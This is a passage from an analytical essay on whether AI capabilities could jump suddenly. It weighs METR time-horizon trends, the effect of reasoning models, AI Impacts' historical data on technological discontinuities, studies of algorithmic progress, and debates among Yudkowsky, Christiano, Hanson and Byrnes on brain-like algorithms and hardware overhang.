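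The longest tasks also have the least certain lengths, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, since a 20% cut equals about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. A more serious problem is that the best models now succeed at nearly everything in the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the current tasks can't show whether the fast trend has continued.

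The horizons also don't apply to work in general. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance programming task paid and how often models succeeded at it. These horizons could therefore rise steeply while the share of all cognitive work that AI can do rises much more slowly.

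### Method or money?

Reasoning models needed a new method, but their developers have also spent heavily on scaling it. If most of the acceleration came from that spending, the acceleration is weaker evidence that a single discovery can cause a jump in capabilities.

The case for the method is strongest at the beginning, when reasoning training added little to the cost of a model. A later comparison also supports it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, but scored 12.4 points higher on the index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model. However, some of GPT-5's advantage came from longer thinking, which OpenAI pays for when people use the model.

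Spending grew quickly throughout this period. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But training budgets had been growing fast for years before o1, so growth at the same pace wouldn't explain why the trend became steeper in 2024.

The new method may have given developers a kind of training they could scale up quickly because it started out using little compute. Suppose reasoning training takes 1% of a laboratory's training compute. Increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes half of the compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers can therefore scale a method very rapidly soon after it appears, but this has to end when the method takes up a large share of their compute. If so, the steeper trend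 comes partly from the discovery and partly from the scaling. Part of it could be temporary, though the index hadn't slowed by the middle of 2026.

The timing of the acceleration is another reason to doubt how much of it reasoning models explain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1's preview, and that METR's horizons accelerated in October. Each date comes from a method that looks for a single break, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more continuous. But non-reasoning models also improved faster. Their best score rose from 130.0 to 137.6 between June 2024 and February 2025, a rate of 11 points a year, compared with 3.0 over the previous 15 months.

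Some of that may be an indirect effect of reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, counts as a non-reasoning model, but DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of an early reasoning model. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning in general. Still, the speed-up among ordinary models suggests that comparing the two lines gives o1's method credit for some progress that would have happened without it. (AI's own help with research could be another cause, though probably a minor one as early as 2024.)

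### Was even this advance gradual?

The change was less sudden inside the laboratories than it looked from outside. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before the preview, and chain-of-thought prompting was older still. Scores also kept rising after the first public release, from 135.8 for the preview to 142.7 for the full o1 three months later and 147.1 for its successor, o3, in April 2025. If OpenAI had published every version as it went along, public scores would probably have risen earlier and more gradually.

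However, this doesn't remove the jump altogether. Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, o1-mini and o1 produced the two largest increases in the best score on the index, of 6.6 and 6.0 points. The next largest was 3.2. Outsiders also get little warning of preparation within a laboratory, since users, competitors and governments mostly see what a company releases.

More importantly, a lasting increase in the pace of progress can matter more than a one-off jump. Davidson's best guess is that the transition will take five years. A one-off tenfold gain would shorten it by about 15 months, while doubling the pace would shorten it by two and a half years, as much as a one-off 100-fold gain. If reasoning models doubled the pace of progress across all cognitive work, and the faster pace lasted, they brought full automation closer by more than their tenfold gain suggests.

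Both conditions are doubtful. The evidence for a faster rate comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and the spending behind it can't keep growing at the same pace forever. But even a few years of faster progress would change what counts as a jump. When the best score rises by 14 points a year, another rise as large and as fast as the one in late 2024 would be a discontinuity of only about five months.

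## How often have other algorithms and technologies jumped?

The Transformer and reasoning models are only two cases, both from the last decade of one field. A longer record might show how often a single invention puts a technology far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to compile one, covering technologies ranging from pyramids to particle accelerators.

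### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. For each case they examined, the researchers chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and looked for historical records of it. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas and left around fifty suggestions unexamined.

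At each new record, they judged whether the trend so far looked linear or exponential, and measured any jump in years of progress on that trend. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from an established trend rather than a noisy one.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
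| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because some events affected more than one trend.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase equals about 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years from the full data. There may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar, because it isn't clear that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

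*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists some features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. The weapons used a newly discovered physical phenomenon that releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so there was no weak early version to make the trend more gradual.

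The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was also a large jump, but it came from a technology that had been improving for years. A modified bomber averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which AI Impacts counts as a 351-year jump in how fast a military payload could cross. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes got faster every year after that, but the record for crossing the Atlantic reflected none of this progress until a plane could fly some 1,600 miles without landing, when sixteen years of it appeared at once.

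Jumps of this second kind are partly predictable. Grace points out that someone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have foreseen the jump that intercontinental missiles produced in 1957.

### From 38 trends to a base rate

The base rate of jumps depends heavily on whether it is measured per year or as a share of progress. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 0.5% over the five years that Davidson expects the transition from 20% to full automation to take. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The two numbers differ so much because many of the trends run for centuries in which very little happened. AI makes a lot of progress in a few years, so the share of progress is probably the better guide, though it is harder to turn into a probability.

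Both numbers are too high as estimates for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large, robust jump. If people suggest 12 of those 50 and only 26 of the other 950, investigators will find jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, when the true rate is 5%. AI Impacts found this same 32% and treats it as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower rate of 8%. It counts "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumes that a third of them, or 4, would qualify as large and robust after a closer look.

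Trends that track a single feature of a product also seem to jump more often than trends that track something close to its main purpose. The sixteen trends of the first kind, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average. The six of the second kind, such as how much cotton a gin could clean in a day, had 0.3 each, and none of those jumps was large. The steamship *Great Eastern* shows why single features might jump more often. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of around 400 years, but it ran at a loss and never filled its cargo holds. Engineers can push one feature a long way if they are willing to sacrifice everything else. The share of cognitive work that AI can do is much more like a main purpose than a single feature, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in it, although six trends is a small sample.

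Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it by nearly 60 kelvin, or about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern resembles what happened after o1, when the steeper trend soon mattered more than the initial jump.

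### Chess, Go and image recognition

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of the AI trends it measured. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results, from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another. Between 1984 and 2018, the largest departure from the trend was a four-year jump in 2008. Some of the jump came from hardware, because the association introduced faster computers just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. But two other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware also jumped around then, so some of it must have come from better software.

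AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, is often treated as the start of modern AI. The contest's best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet lowered it to 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts this improvement into years of progress in three ways.

| Measure | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | Progress in 2012, in years | Jump |
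|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the last two more plausible, since cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three results are fragile because the trend before AlexNet is based on only two contests. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which would make the jumps about 3, 5 and 7 years.

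Go might have been the best test of a breakthrough in AI, but AI Impacts never measured it. According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts listed Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, among its promising projects as a particularly important case to check. In the three decades up to 2013, Go programs improved by about one stone a year (a stone is one step of playing strength among amateurs). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs took over 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beating the world's top-ranked player in May 2017.

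The end of that period was much faster than the rest. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a version of its program AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself, and which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{89}{11} \approx 363 \text{ points}$$

A match between two related programs can exaggerate the difference in their strength against other opponents. DeepMind also trained its strongest Go programs with far more compute than was usual at the time, so the method doesn't explain all of their strength. Still, Go is the most likely place in the history of AI to find a jump bigger than AlexNet's, and the absence of Go is the most important gap in the AI Impacts data.

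### Gradual progress in six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers algorithms for logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed at least half as much to progress as better hardware, and at most about as much. The improvements were mostly incremental, and progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years.

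The logic puzzles show that a smooth average can include large jumps on individual problems. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a program has to decide whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Grace compared the best solving times for 189 problems that appeared in two successive contests, two years apart. On average the later time was 65% of the earlier one, but improvements on individual problems ranged from nothing to nearly 100%, and some problems took longer than before.

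Results that the researcher João Marques-Silva picked to illustrate fast progress look very different. The next table gives the times for a 1994 program and for GRASP, a 1996 program that learned a new condition from every dead end it reached.

| Problem | 1994 program | GRASP, 1996 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 13.57 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 62x |
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 seconds | 0.02 seconds | About 16,000x |
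| design_3 | Over 1,800 seconds | 3.93 seconds | Over 450x |
| fifo8_300 | Over 1,800 seconds | Over 1,800 seconds | Unknown |

This looks like a breakthrough. The two programs may not have run on the same hardware, but two years of chip improvements could explain only a small part of a 16,000-fold gain. But the gain differed by a factor of more than 250 between two problems of the same general kind, and some problems still couldn't be solved. If AI research produced something similar, a 10,000x gain on one benchmark would be a poor guide to the gain on another.

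Grace warns that her sample may be too optimistic, since people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. The sample also ends in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning has sped up since then. The smooth curves are therefore least informative about machine learning, the field most relevant to this question.

### Why textbook algorithms improve in large steps

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced selection bias by starting from 57 textbooks. They took every problem that was identified as important in the textbooks and had at least one research paper about it, then traced its algorithms through more than 1,137 papers. This gave 113 families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. Just under half of the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

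They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it changed how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem. In the maximum subarray problem, for example, the task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of $n$ numbers, some of them negative. The obvious method adds up every possible stretch separately, which takes roughly $n^3$ operations. Within five years, researchers had reduced this to $n$.

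| Growth in operations | Date | 1,000 numbers | 1 million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | 1977 | 10^9 | 10^18 |
| $n^2$ | 1977–79 | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| $n \log n$ | 1977–79 | 10^4 | 2 × 10^7 |
| $n$ | 1982 | 10^3 | 10^6 |

A computer that does a billion operations a second would take about 32 years to process a million numbers with the first method and a thousandth of a second with the last. The total speedup is $n^3/n = n^2$, so it grows with the length of the list, from a million-fold for 1,000 numbers to a trillion-fold for a million. For comparison, the Computing Community Consortium (2024) estimates that hardware improved about 30,000-fold over thirty years.

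This is why Sherry and Thompson's comparison with hardware comes out differently for different problem sizes.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The gains came in large but infrequent steps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. Each year, an algorithm whose operations grew with $n^3$ had a 1.55% chance of being replaced by one whose operations grew with $n^2$, and an $n^2$ algorithm had a 0.5% chance of being replaced by one that scaled with $n$. Over five years, those chances are about 7.5% and 2.5%. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families then known. Progress has slowed since, possibly because some algorithms had reached their theoretical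 limit.

Sherry and Thompson found jumps where Grace found smooth curves, largely because they measured different things. Grace mostly used the performance of working programs, which also improve through many small refinements that leave the growth rate unchanged. Sherry and Thompson ignored those refinements and gave each algorithm its full theoretical gain from the moment it appeared. This usually makes little difference in the end, as they showed by counting the actual steps for 65% of the families. But the theoretically fastest ways to multiply large matrices have so much overhead that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented them.

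### One improvement, several sizes

Chess shows how much the size of an improvement depends on the measure. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares Fritz, from 1998, with Stockfish, from 2021, at different computing budgets. Stockfish needs about 100 times less computation to match Fritz at a small budget, and about 500 times less at a large one. Its advantage in compute therefore grows with scale, even though its Elo lead over Fritz at equal budgets shrinks.

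These results are compatible because extra computation helps less and less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times as much computation adds 200 points to Fritz's rating at a small budget and 120 at a large one. A 100x advantage at the small budget is two tenfold steps, or 400 points, while a 500x advantage at the large budget is 2.7 steps, or 324 points. Grace's 2013 report describes early evidence of this effect from the 1970s, when letting a chess program look one level further ahead added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that.

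If we instead measure the same 23 years of progress by how much more computation Fritz would need to match Stockfish, the factor is more than ten billion. Yet the best program's rating rose almost in a straight line over most of that time. An enormous compute-equivalent gain therefore doesn't prove that performance jumped, because the old method may just have almost stopped improving with extra computation.

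*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a similar experiment with an earlier version of Stockfish. With the computing power of an ordinary PC from 1997, it had a rating of about 3,000, and on a type of PC available in 1994 it matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997. Ordinary PCs were therefore powerful enough for superhuman chess years before the software existed, so one discovery could have caused a jump. It didn't, because the software improved in many small steps. The strongest later programs also use neural networks, which nobody could have trained on the computers of the 1990s, so part of the software did depend on better hardware.

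Measurements of algorithmic progress can also miss jumps that produce new capabilities, because they can only begin once some system has reached the chosen level of performance. In an analysis that OpenAI published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to train a network as accurate as AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They suggested, without measuring it, that breakthroughs may also have cut the computation needed to reach a new capability for the first time. If so, the computation needed would have dropped sharply at the discovery and then declined gradually, and the data cover only the gradual decline.

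A smooth model such as Davidson's in effect extends the trend backwards. With a halving time of 16 months, matching AlexNet in 2008 should have taken eight times as much computation as in 2012. If the methods of 2008 would have needed 1,000 times as much, the model underestimates the improvement by a factor of 125, just when a new capability becomes possible. Full automation by definition requires capabilities that no AI has yet had, so another sudden drop in the computation required could occur within the effective FLOP gap.

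But we are mostly guessing about how common and how large such cliffs are, since nobody has trained the older methods at such a scale. A cliff also need not look dramatic at the time. AlexNet may be an example, and it put image recognition only three to six years ahead of its trend.

### What carries over to general AI

The huge gains that Sherry and Thompson found depend on making the number of operations grow more slowly with the size of the problem. In machine learning, a better method's advantage can also grow with scale, but much less. The best subarray algorithm's advantage over the original one grows 100-fold when the list gets ten times longer, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.4 when training compute grows tenfold. Learning from examples has no known equivalent of going from $n^3$ operations to $n$, though nobody has proved that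 there isn't one.

General AI capability is also an average over thousands of tasks, while a SAT solver or a subarray algorithm does one thing. The average rises more smoothly if breakthroughs on different tasks come at different times, as they did for individual SAT problems. But one method can improve many tasks, as neural networks did for image recognition, speech, translation and games. If it improved them at the same time, the average would jump too.

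Another reason to expect smooth progress is that algorithms may depend on hardware. Robin Hanson's post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas they can't explore until computers get faster. Algorithms would then improve about as fast as computing power grows. This fits the scale-dependent improvements in language models, though progress could still jump if many such ideas became testable at once.

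The transatlantic flight may be the most useful precedent, because a smooth rise in one quantity produced a jump in another once the first crossed a threshold. AI has similar thresholds. A client rejects a project if one step is bad, so steady gains in reliability could suddenly make many more projects acceptable, and the amount of useful work would jump without a breakthrough.

These rates are a poor guide to the chance that one discovery carries AI across most of the gap, which none of the studies measures. Davidson's 6% for a jump of more than ten years is within the range of the five-year rates above, from 0.5% to 7.5%, but the jump could be much smaller. If the transition would otherwise take five years, four years of sudden progress would cover most of it, and AI Impacts doesn't count a four-year jump as substantial. Chess had one jump of that size in 34 years, which would imply about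 a 15% chance in any five-year period, and image recognition had one within three years of the first ImageNet contest. However, each of those jumps occurred in one narrow field, and a jump of the same size across all cognitive work would presumably be rarer.

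## Could a new kind of algorithm succeed suddenly where scaling had not?

The largest gains on record would not carry AI across a gap of four orders of magnitude. But researchers measured those gains by comparing methods that could do the same things. A method that does something older ones can't do at any practical scale might not follow the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also points out that many past improvements helped more at larger scale, which is weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the size of future progress.

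Several writers give reasons to expect such a method. Their arguments make a sudden success plausible but are much weaker evidence about when it might happen or whether a less capable version of the method would come first.

### The last missing part

AI may need several parts before it can do certain work at all, so the other parts only become useful once the last one is added. AI Impacts compares this to writing a word processor, which is useless when half finished. Research could advance steadily for years but produce few useful results until the last part is ready.

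Suppose that success on long projects is the product of five abilities, each scored from 0 to 1. Four of them are at 0.9, and the fifth, learning on the job, is at 0.01. The product is 0.9^4 × 0.01, or about 0.007. Perfecting the four strong abilities would raise it only to 0.01, but raising the weak one to 0.9 would bring it to 0.59, a 90-fold increase. If scaling improves only the strong abilities, it will look like a dead end until someone finds a way to improve the fifth.

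Programmers are familiar with this. As niplav points out, an algorithm that is 99% finished usually doesn't provide even 1% of the benefit, because it doesn't work. People who train neural networks tend to have the opposite intuition, since a network with a weak component usually still runs but gives worse answers. In the example, researchers might raise the fifth ability first to 0.1 and later to 0.3, so the product would go from 0.007 to 0.07 and then 0.2 before reaching 0.59.

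Paul Christiano expects this more gradual pattern. In his essay "Takeoff speeds", he argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much (discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If an ability is valuable enough, developers will accept a slow or expensive version of it, so it should first appear in a poor form.

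AI Impacts makes a related economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. The argument works well when manufacturers know what they are aiming for, but less well for an unknown algorithm, because developers can't direct money towards an idea they haven't had yet.

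Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions usually exist but denies that their effects are proportionate. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the impact. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor. Each generation of a chain reaction multiplies the number of neutrons by a factor $k$, so $n$ generations multiply it by $k^n$. After 10,000 generations, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if $k$ is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if $k$ is 1.001. A nearly critical reactor preceded the first critical one by only about an hour.

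Another of his examples, the Wright brothers, supports both sides. None of their earlier machines was an 80% slower version of the Flyer, so powered flight did have a threshold. But the Flyer was a poor means of transport, and no plane crossed the Atlantic nonstop for another sixteen years. The missing part of an AI could likewise work for the first time on one particular day but take years to become useful.

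### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that one small addition could have very wide effects is human evolution. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises his argument that human and chimpanzee brains are biologically very similar, and the transition to humans was fast by evolutionary standards, yet the two species use their intelligence in very different ways. There may therefore be some "secret sauce" that, once found, allows very rapid progress.

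Humans can also do things that evolution never selected for. Yudkowsky explains that our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and that people later used the same kind of brain to master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of nuclear power. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he infers that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like design was enough to make humans capable in many fields at once.

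Christiano replies that evolution optimised for survival and reproduction, not for making chimpanzees useful. A process can make smooth progress on what it optimises while other features change abruptly. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because it explains why AI might differ from the one known example but doesn't describe how AI would progress instead.

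AI Impacts questions whether individual humans are so much more intelligent. Our success may come mostly from groups that share inventions through language. If so, language models have had much of this advantage from the start, since they learn from what people have written, and any jump still to come may be smaller.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also objects that AI is designed differently from the human brain, so it will probably become useful in many fields before it overtakes people in all of them. By contrast, if someone could scale up a chimpanzee's brain, it would probably overtake people in almost everything within about a factor of two in size, because its design is nearly the same as a human brain's. The reviewer doesn't consider this objection conclusive, since a very capable AI could use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses, as people use vehicles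 to outrun cheetahs.

This is roughly what has happened with language models, which already do some paid work while failing at other tasks that people find easy. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore a poor description of progress so far. It works better as evidence that an AI of some other design could become general quickly. How quickly is unclear, because nobody knows how to convert millions of years of evolution into years of research.

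### A simple algorithm like the brain's

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives the most specific account of what such a design might be. He thinks that language models will never be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He argues that some other algorithm must be able to, since people do it. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack.

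His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers, and Byrnes regards it as one learning algorithm that starts with random settings and learns almost everything from experience. The design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, which is rather small. People invented farming, science and rockets using this same design, without modification. There are dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does.

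If Byrnes is right, automating the remaining work might not require many separate improvements. A person can work out the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve within hours, without needing a specially designed brain. An AI with the same kind of learning algorithm could learn robotics or industrial design in the same way, so one discovery could automate tasks that seem to have little in common.

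Byrnes also makes some very bold guesses about the resources this would take.

| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Compute for training | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022, or about one gaming graphics card |
| Time for a training run | A couple of weeks |
| Research from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
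| Time until someone makes the discovery | Probably 5 to 25 years |

A thousandth of the compute used in the largest training run of 2022 is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A good gaming card, which can perform roughly 10^14 FLOP a second, would take almost a year to do that much. About 25 such cards could finish in two weeks, and a small company could easily afford them.

The research estimate is the most surprising, because the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, which gives them impressive abilities early but makes it hard to go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. But he argues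 that whatever kept it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing any intellectual work that language models couldn't, so once it could do such work, most of the obstacles to superintelligence would already be gone.

Such an algorithm might still be undiscovered even though it would be very profitable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but mentions a few simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. A large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution either. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and its proof might turn out to be short.

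AI Impacts finds the general version of this argument, in which intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, weak. Large jumps are rare even though society has discovered many simple things, so simplicity doesn't seem to be enough to cause one. AI Impacts would change its view if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than its investigation suggests.

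Robin Hanson objects that innovation rarely depends on one central idea. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his position, many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each technology provides a starting point for others. Gears led to steam engines, for example, and steam engines led to railways. If brains are like this too, the cortex might contain twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. An AI that copied only some of them would have some of the cortex's abilities and would improve as researchers added the rest.

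Evolution gives some support to this view. Natural selection doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, so each innovation in the brain was probably useful, or at least harmless, when it appeared. But researchers who copy a finished design don't have to add the parts in the same order. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, for example, might find that it didn't move until the last valve was in place.

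The record of language models doesn't clearly support Hanson's view. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction attributes most of the measured gains to the Transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and training text, which looks more like a few big ideas than many small ones. Yet those gains took years to arrive in full, as Hanson would expect. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that even if language models did progress through many small improvements, this was because they rely heavily on data and compute, and the pattern wouldn't apply to a brain-like AI.

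The cortex proves that an efficient general learning algorithm is possible, but its efficiency is weaker evidence that the transition would be sudden. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain does, and laboratories with large data centres could build and sell those versions well before anyone trained one on 25 gaming cards. Developers might also combine a partial version with a language model, which would raise capabilities in smaller steps. Byrnes doubts that imitation and brain-like learning combine well, but nobody can test this without the algorithm.

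His estimate of 5 to 25 years also makes a jump in any particular year fairly unlikely. If the discovery were equally likely at any time in that range, there would be a 10% chance of it in any two-year period. His scenario doesn't depend on how much work AI can already do, unlike the claim that partial automation would cause a jump. He expects language models to help with the discovery only as useful tools, much like a search engine.

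### A trick that completes existing models

The reviewer of Davidson's draft thought nearly the opposite, that current models might already have almost everything they need. The possible last steps in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* include another trick like chain of thought, a "cascade" in which several calls to language models build on one another, and a change of design that helps a model combine familiar ideas in new ways. The reviewer thought there was a good chance that a trick of this kind would supply what was missing within the decade.

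A new algorithm could have large effects because the model would already be strong in other ways. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. A car can't replace a human driver until it is good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve suddenly when such cars become common. Similarly, the first AI able to run a long project might already know more than any person and work much faster.

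AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. Drivers already use computers for navigation, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. But people can't use every strength this way. If a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, a driver has no way to combine its reactions with their own steering.

AI that works fast but unreliably is an intermediate case. People can use its drafts but have to check them, so the work goes only as fast as the checking. A new algorithm that made checking unnecessary would immediately let the work go as fast as the AI. This is a better argument for a jump than the general hope for another advance like chain of thought, though it only applies to work in which checking is the main bottleneck. Reasoning models, the most successful development of chain of thought so far, brought a large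 improvement but still left most work unautomated.

### Why a later discovery would find more chips

Chips that developers buy for one method may also be able to run its successor. This is the hardware overhang argument:

1. Developers buy more and more chips because the old method becomes more useful as it grows.
2. Someone finds a better method that runs on the same chips.
3. The first large training run can use far more compute than it could have if the discovery had come earlier.
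4. When training ends, the same chips can run many copies of the new AI.
5. The copies earn money or do research, which pays for or speeds up further improvements.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and guesses that 3.5-fold is more likely in future. At these rates, a discovery that came three years later would have 43 to 91 times as much compute available. One that came five years later would have about 500 to 1,800 times as much, though such fast growth would be hard to sustain for that long.

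The number of copies follows from a short calculation. Of the six FLOP per parameter per token that training takes, two produce the prediction and four correct the model, so running a finished model takes about two. If a model has $N$ parameters and its developer trained it on $D$ tokens, the compute for one training run could generate

$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens}$$

Suppose training took 90 days and used two trillion tokens. Over the next 90 days, the same chips could generate six trillion tokens, or about 770,000 a second. If one worker's output is equivalent to ten tokens a second, that would match the output of 77,000 people working around the clock. The actual number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. If each answer needed 100 times as many tokens of thinking, the chips would match at most about 770 people.

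AI Impacts describes an even larger version of the overhang. Searching for a good design may take much more compute than training it, and training takes much more than running it. By the time a search succeeds, there might be enough compute to do a great deal of training and run a vast number of copies.

AI Impacts nevertheless thinks the argument rests on a confusion, because easy copying could amplify a jump that has some other cause but couldn't cause one. Almost every product takes much less work to make again than to make the first time, and software is especially easy to copy. Yet jumps are rare in most products, because there are usually already many copies of something slightly worse. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, for example, but it replaces audio players that were nearly as good.

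This is a strong reply. In late 2026 the chips already run useful AI systems, so the size of the overhang depends on both the number of chips and how much better the new method would be. If the method doubled the value of each chip's work, total output would at most double. To cause a large jump, it would have to do work that the old systems couldn't do however much was spent on them, so the argument again depends on the missing part and the undiscovered algorithm.

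Christiano adds that investors have good reason to fund the weaker version first. If it is worth raising a sum of money for an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it, because the earlier AI would bring six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes the returns to investment are smooth. He also argues that investors need an exciting result before they commit $100 million, and that the slightly weaker version may not provide one. The decision to invest would then be another threshold, and a promising method could get 100 times as much compute soon after crossing it.

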